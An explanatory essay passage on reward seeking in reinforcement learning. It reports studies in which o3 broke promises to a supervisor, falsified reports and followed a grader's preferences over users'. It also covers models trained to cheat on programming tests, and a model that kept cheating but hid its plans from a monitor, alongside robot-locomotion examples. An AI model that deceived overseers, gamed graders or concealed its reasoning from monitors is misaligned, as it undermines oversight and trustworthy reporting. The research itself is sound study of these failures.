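1. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents set in a fictional world. In this world, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style of programming, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
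2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, which described what each side preferred but not how AI models behave.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used the style.

If G is the grader, D the other authority, f the style and ¬f its opposite, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

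where R is the share of answers in style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The comparison needs two opposed authorities because of a problem in the researchers' early attempts, which changed only one belief at a time. A model that learned what the grader wanted could infer that users wanted it too, and follow the grader's style in order to please the users.

Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late training, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to authorities in general. The growth was clear on short programming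 tasks, but weaker and less certain on two other sets that the researchers examined separately.

They then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In a programming test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task. The late version broke its promise in 87% of cases when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. The early version broke it in 40% and 24% of cases, respectively. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the early and late versions, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

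These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward only builds habits unrelated to reward, because the late model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The results also fit a selection process in which reasoning about the grader starts out weak and grows.

But the honesty test doesn't show that o3 was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues use a weaker condition, counting a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. When the grader rewarded finishing the task, a model that broke its promise got both the reward and a finished task, so it didn't have to choose between them. The number test is stronger evidence, because a model can't follow both the hint and the instructions. The late model often, but not always, followed the hint.

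The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. For one feature of style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. Kimi K2.5 showed a smaller increase, from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention the exploits the models had learned, so the cheating seems to have come with a broader tendency to follow graders. Marks and colleagues (2025), in an earlier experiment cited by Højmark and colleagues, gave a model new beliefs about what reward models prefer, and it behaved accordingly.

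The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. Training on invented documents may also have unintended effects on a model, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked. A bias in the documents could exaggerate the grader's importance at any one stage, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew, since all versions trained on the same kind of documents.

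### One behaviour, several possible motives

Even if a model seeks reward, it is hard to tell why. Readers of the number test disagreed about the model's motive. One argued that only a model interested in immediate reward would take such obvious bait, because a schemer would avoid giving itself away. The essay's author replied that a schemer might see little risk in it, since nobody would do expensive retraining over a toy test. The author concluded that current methods can't classify the model.

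OpenAI similarly reports that by the end of this training, the model's reasoning about tests had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. *From personas to intentions* argues more generally that most ways of describing a model's character rely on familiar situations, where different motives lead to similar behaviour.

A reward-seeking model can also be wrong about the reward. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which the model should refuse dangerous instructions. The model may recognise the test and still conclude that it will score best by following them. Someone who knows the real reward and assumes the model will maximise it would then wrongly predict a refusal.

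Reasoning about graders doesn't always lead to cheating either. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical reply to OpenAI's work on the subject, quotes OpenAI's finding that successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments during the period studied. OpenAI's researchers also found no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests from earlier Anthropic work. A model that reasons about what a grader rewards may be trying to understand the task, and if the grader rewards the right thing, both aims lead to the same behaviour.

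Supporters of each view can explain most of this evidence. Those who look for the highest-scoring policy can cite the rise in grader-following, and can attribute the lower rate in the finished o3 to its safety training, which changed what scored well. Turner's supporters can reply that this supports their view, because further training changed the model's habits and the original reward alone would not have predicted the result. Those who favour selection models can accept both explanations, but so far they have had to choose most of the numbers in their models by hand. The views would be easier to distinguish if their supporters committed to predictions before the training runs.

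### How have advance predictions fared?

Predictions of scores have done well. Gao and colleagues' formula for the score reached by picking the best of n answers held far beyond the data they used to choose it. This is a demanding test, because a wrong formula could easily have failed so far outside that data.

Predictions of how an agent will earn its reward have been less reliable. Baker and colleagues didn't foresee that the seekers in their hide-and-seek game would ride boxes, although they knew the exact reward and had built the simulator.

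Predictions of behaviour in new situations have had mixed results. Biddulph underestimated how much the trained loan officer's answers depended on its written reasoning, and other researchers wrongly expected that forbidding a model to cheat would make it defiant in general. Brown and Young did better. Their model also predicted the preferences of agents that had gone through more stages of training than the agents they fitted it to, but these agents were in the same kind of maze and chose between the same kinds of object.

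Højmark and colleagues stated several expectations and then tested them. They expected the late version of o3 to be more sensitive to the grader than the early one when honesty was at stake, and it was. They also expected models trained to cheat to show larger gaps than the originals, which was generally true, though Kimi K2.5 was a partial exception on one set of tasks. To check their method, they trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and expected each to favour whoever it was trained to please in every comparison. But the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

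This is a good record, but the researchers predicted only the direction of each change. A guess about whether a gap will grow or shrink is right half the time, and their predictions aren't independent because they all use the same method. They didn't have to predict how large a gap would be or which new habit a model would develop. Predicting that a model will side more with its grader is also very different from predicting a specific new habit, such as talking about goblins.

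Geodesic proposes an experiment to test a more specific prediction. Researchers would teach several copies of a language model a harmless habit that doesn't affect the reward, such as calling code bugs "goblins", with each copy showing the habit in a different share of its answers. They would then train all the copies on the same programming tasks. If a head start works as it does in the toy model, the copies that used the word more often at the start should also use it more often at the end, and the differences should grow while the models are still learning to solve the tasks.

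## How can one find out why an agent behaves oddly, and stop it?

Designers who didn't foresee the push-ups can still experiment on the agent. They can prevent the push-ups, change the reward or the box, and train new agents under the same conditions. The four explanations predict different results, but one test is rarely enough to decide between them.

### Six tests for the push-ups

| Test | Push-ups make no difference | Push-ups help the lift | The reward pays for them by mistake | They are a habit from elsewhere |
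|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent push-ups, no retraining | Success stays the same | Success falls | Success stays the same or rises, reward falls | Success stays the same or rises |
| Prevent push-ups and retrain | Success stays the same | Success stays lower, unless the agent finds a substitute | Success stays the same or rises, reward stays lower | Success stays the same or rises |
| Train new agents from several random starts | Some do push-ups, others don't | Most do push-ups | Most do push-ups | Push-ups recur only if the earlier training is repeated |
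| Remove one reward term at a time and train new agents | No term matters consistently | Only the reward for lifting matters | Push-ups lose their advantage without the faulty term | Only a term from the earlier training matters |
| Charge a small cost for push-ups | They fade, perhaps very slowly | They stay if the cost is below the benefit | They stay if the cost is below the net gain | They fade where the agent pays, and may return elsewhere |
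| Put the box on a table, so that starting near the floor no longer helps | Success is still the same with and without them | Their advantage disappears, if this was how they helped | The reward still favours them | The agent may carry on regardless |

The most direct test is to prevent the push-ups. The designers make the agent stand still during the wait, return control to it when the lock opens, and count the successful lifts. Suppose success falls from 82% to 60%. The loss of the push-ups could account for the whole drop, but the agent may also be bad at lifting from a standing position because it has hardly ever started from one.

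Retraining the agent with push-ups still prevented shows how much of the drop came from unfamiliarity and how much from losing the push-ups. If success climbs back to 80%, unfamiliarity accounted for 20 of the 22 points and the push-ups for only two. The designers should give a second copy the same extra training with push-ups allowed, because practice alone can improve the lift. They also need to watch the retrained agent, because it may replace the push-ups with squats that have the same effect. Success would then return to 82% even though the push-ups were useful.

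Training new agents from several random starts shows whether the habit depends on luck. If drift produces push-ups in half of all runs, the chance that five new runs all show them is only about 3%. But a useless habit can also recur, for instance because untrained networks move more often than they rest, and a useful one can be missing from most runs if agents rarely discover it.

A walking robot illustrates the difficulty. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), Fu, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a set speed. When they removed the energy penalty from the reward, every resulting policy made the robot tap its feet on the ground at high frequency. Such a regular result is unlikely to be pure chance, but the experiment doesn't show whether the tapping helped the policies earn reward. It may have, because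 reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapid signals to earn high rewards, according to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026).

Removing reward terms one at a time can miss a cause if two terms reward the same behaviour, because either one is enough to sustain it. Training new agents for this test is also important. A finished agent may keep doing push-ups after the faulty bonus is gone because nothing discourages them.

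The penalty test has the same weakness, since an entrenched habit can take 100,000 episodes to fade. With new agents, however, it can measure how much reward the push-ups add. If agents learn them with a penalty of 0.01 per wait but not with 0.03, the push-ups add between 0.01 and 0.03 to the reward. The designers have to compare success rates to find out whether that gain comes from better lifting or from a faulty bonus.

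Changing the environment can test each suspected benefit of the behaviour separately. Putting the box on a table tests whether push-ups help by bringing the hands near the floor. If the push-ups instead help the agent keep time, the table will make no difference, but a lock that opens at random moments should remove the benefit.

### Studying agents as if they were animals

These tests require someone to have noticed the behaviour and guessed what it might be for, which can be the hardest part in a larger environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* borrows methods from research on animals, which also can't explain why they behave as they do.

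Its simulated world, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window of it. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when it is tired, and avoid predators. Food runs out where the agent eats, so the agent has to move on and come back later. The reward at each step depends only on whether health, food, drink and energy are above half their maximum. It is 0.5 if all four are above and −0.3 if all four are below.

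The researchers recorded every movement and divided the paths into phases. In a new arena, a trained agent first looped out from its starting point and back, each time in a new direction. Once it had covered most of the arena, it mainly walked straight between the food patches it had found. It also usually slept in corners, where it met fewer predators. The reward had no term for exploring, and the researchers describe the loops as unexpected in their summary.

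They then used a statistical model to estimate which features of a patch made the agent more likely to return to it. The agent favoured patches that it had visited recently and where it had seen many cows, and avoided those where it had met predators. These correlations don't prove that the agent weighed each factor. For example, a recently visited patch may also be closer. Moving the food or the predators and watching the agent's next choice would be a stronger test.

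The records also showed changes that were hardly visible in the reward. Early in training, agents stayed near the starting point for long periods, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". After about 20,000 rounds of training, they abruptly began to travel further and make more tools. In another comparison, agents that could see only ahead of them had final scores similar to the others' but searched in denser, more local patterns.

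### What looking inside the network adds

An agent walking towards food may have planned its route, or it may be choosing each step as it goes. The two can look the same from outside, so the researchers also examined the network's memory, a list of 512 numbers that changes at every step. They trained a simple formula, called a decoder, to estimate the agent's position from these numbers. Its estimates were better than chance for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past and future.

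The researchers take this as a sign of planning, but an agent's current position and heading are already enough to make a fair guess about where it will be 50 steps later. A decoder also shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it.

The researchers had also trained the agent to predict its own position. Without this extra objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agent did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. So tracking its position probably helps the agent in large arenas, but the network didn't learn to do so from the foraging reward alone.

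Internal measurements can mislead in other ways too. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* cites findings that common measures of similarity between networks can lead to inconsistent conclusions, and argues that neural activity alone is often not enough to explain what a network computes. Similarly, a language model's written reasoning is easy to read but may leave out what decided the answer, as it did with the loan officer.

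Changing the internal state is more informative than reading it. Suau and colleagues swapped the remembered colour in the T-maze and found that a fully trained agent no longer responded to it. Designers who find a count of push-ups in the box-lifting agent's memory could change it from ten to fifteen. If the agent then gets up too early, it uses the push-ups to keep time. If its behaviour stays the same, the count is probably a by-product.

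### Charging for movement

Once the designers know the cause, they can choose a remedy. If the agent makes movements that don't affect the task, the obvious remedy is to penalize energy use. With such a penalty, Fu and colleagues' robots walked at low speed, trotted at medium speed and bounced at high speed, although the reward didn't specify a gait.

Useful movement takes energy too, so an energy penalty can also discourage it. Suppose a successful lift of the box earns 1 and each attempt carries a penalty of 0.05. A trained agent that succeeds 80% of the time still earns 0.75 per attempt on average. But a beginner that succeeds 1% of the time loses 0.04, so training teaches it to stand still before it has learned to lift. *RMA* (2021) reports that a walking robot given the full penalties from the start "learns to stay in place". Starting with very small penalties and raising them gradually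 solved the problem.

The robot of Fu and colleagues also learned to stand still first, but then began to walk without any change in the penalty. Their reward formula suggests why. At a target speed of 0.9 metres per second, a robot that stands still gets a survival bonus of 18 per step and loses all of it for missing the target. At the 0.97 metres per second it eventually reached, it loses only about 1.4 for the wrong speed and 1.6 for energy, so it keeps about 15. Each small increase in speed towards the target also raises the reward, so the robot can learn to walk little by little, whereas the box-lifting agent gets nothing for almost lifting the box.

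Weighting energy efficiency too heavily can stop a robot from moving, even when it is also rewarded for speed. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, tried several weights for a reward for using less energy per distance travelled. At a weight of 0, their four-legged robot bounced on all four feet at every speed. At 1, it changed gait efficiently as it sped up. At 1.5, it stopped moving whenever the commanded speed was above 1.9 metres per second. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.5 was enough to cause this failure, although Liang and colleagues say that the results aren't very sensitive to the weight.

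Designers may accept somewhat worse performance in return for lower energy use. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a moderate penalty reduced power use by more than 30% and made the robot slightly less accurate at matching its commanded speed. In *LoComposition* (2026), higher energy weights made a robot more efficient but less able to cross difficult terrain.

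A penalty can also cause new odd behaviour. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a robot that gets its main reward at the end of an episode for being near a target, and is penalised for movement on the way. With a discount factor of 0.99, a movement penalty counts only 37% as much if it comes 100 steps later, so the robot does best by setting off late. The designers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

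### Saving energy only when the task allows it

Designers can set a limit on energy use instead of guessing the right penalty. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ECO* with a humanoid robot 70 cm tall. They had first tried ordinary penalties with a wide range of weights, but low weights didn't reduce energy use and high weights made the robot fall frequently.

They then set a limit of 60 joules for a 24-second walk at 0.1 metres per second. The training program raises the penalty while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it when the robot stays below. The resulting policy used less than half as much energy as one trained with an ordinary penalty. But designers still have to find a suitable limit, and each search took about four hours. Training also became less stable when Huang and colleagues added more limits.

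Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, avoid choosing either a penalty or a limit. If J is the task reward and F the energy use, their method, called EIPO, looks for the policy π that solves

minimise F(π), subject to J(π) = max J(π′)

where π′ ranges over all policies. In other words, it saves energy only among the policies that do the task best. Nobody knows the best possible task reward in advance, so the method trains a second policy on the task alone and uses it for comparison. When the energy-saving policy falls behind, the program gives the task more weight.

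In a simulated test of top speed, a four-legged robot trained this way reached 2.86 metres per second. Ordinary training reached 2.12 without an energy penalty and at most 1.64 with one. The method is only supposed to match the best task performance, so its advantage over training on speed alone is surprising. Mahankali and colleagues suspect that adjusting the energy penalty during training helped the robot learn. On flat ground, the method used slightly more energy than a well-chosen penalty did, as expected if the task comes first. It also requires training two policies.

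For the box-lifting agent, this method should remove push-ups that make no difference. But if they raise the success rate by even a tenth of a percentage point, it should keep them, however much energy they use. It would also keep push-ups that earn a faulty bonus, if the designers count that bonus as part of the task reward.

### Smoother movements and human examples

Smoothness penalties are meant to reduce jitter. Some penalise large changes from one action to the next, and others penalise a network whose output changes a lot when its input changes a little. The second kind can interfere with the task. When the lock opens, for example, only one number in the agent's input may change, but the agent should then act completely differently. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between smoothness and expressiveness, the range of responses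 a policy can produce.

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalise only changes between successive actions, and increase the penalty steadily so that the agent can learn the task first. They report that this preserves performance better. Designers can also filter the actions after the network has chosen them, but *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* warns that this makes a robot much slower to react when pushed. None of these methods forbids idle activity as such, so an agent could rock gently through the whole wait with almost no penalty.

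Recordings of people and animals offer another way to get natural movement. In Google DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence*, a network first learns to imitate recorded movements. One part compresses the next stretch of movement into a short code, and another turns that code into commands for the joints. For a new task, the agent learns only which codes to send. Even random codes produce coherent movements, so the agent doesn't start by twitching on the floor. With a small number of recordings of people handling boxes, a simulated humanoid learned to carry a box using only a sparse reward.

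This method needs suitable recordings, and it makes it harder for the agent to find solutions that no person or animal has demonstrated. It also doesn't give the agent a reason to rest, so if the recordings include exercise, the agent may well keep doing push-ups and do them better than before.

### Shorter reasoning

A penalty on the length of a language model's reasoning is the counterpart of an energy penalty. Useless text then lowers the reward, so training should remove passages that don't improve the answer. Like the energy penalty, it can also remove useful work if it is too high.

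Another objection is that even useless reasoning can be informative. With a length penalty, the loan officer might eventually learn to approve or reject applicants without writing anything first. Its earlier text about deficits and retirement was an unreliable guide to its decisions, but it gave observers some idea of which factors the model had once taken into account.

People who study models' written reasoning also disagree about whether brevity makes it easier to monitor. A model penalised for length has to be selective about its wording, and it might learn wording that avoids suspicion. But a longer text has more room for hidden information. An experiment could compare how much information models hide with and without the length penalty.

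### More varied training

Penalties don't help much if the agent has trained in too narrow a range of conditions. When Fu and colleagues trained their robot on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits, despite the energy penalty. Slightly uneven ground led to natural gaits and made the robot lift its feet higher.

However, variety can make learning harder. A single policy trained for all speeds learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted even at speeds where bouncing would have used less energy. The researchers had to first train three specialists, each for a different speed, and have the general policy imitate them at the start of its training.

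For the box-lifting agent, the designers could vary when the lock opens and start some episodes halfway through the wait. This would also disrupt routines that the agent follows instead of responding to the lock. Such variation helps against habits that are harmful in some of the new situations, but does little against push-ups that make no difference in any of them.

### Why punishing a quirk can leave its cause in place

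Suppose the designers don't investigate and just subtract 0.02 from the reward for every push-up. In the version with the faulty bonus, the agent earned 0.01 each time its torso rose, and ten push-ups reduced its success rate from 80% to 75%. Push-ups now reduce the agent's total reward, but squats also raise the torso. If ten squats are just as tiring, the agent earns 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85 by doing them, the same as it used to earn with push-ups. The agent stops doing push-ups but lifts no more boxes than before.

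The designers should instead repair the bonus, for example with potential-based shaping. After retraining, the success rate should return to 80%. The measured reward will fall from 0.85 to 0.80, so anyone who watches only the reward could mistake the repair for a failure.

Punishment can also fail to address other causes. If the push-ups helped the lift, forbidding them makes the agent perform worse or leads it to a substitute. If they appeared because nothing favours rest over movement, some other movement can take their place. And if the agent can tell when the penalty applies, it may learn to avoid push-ups only then.

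Penalising a language model for the visible sign of a problem can make the problem harder to detect. In the OpenAI experiment where a monitor penalised stated plans to cheat on programming tests, the model kept cheating because it was still rewarded for passing without solving the task, but it stopped stating the plans that would have alerted developers.
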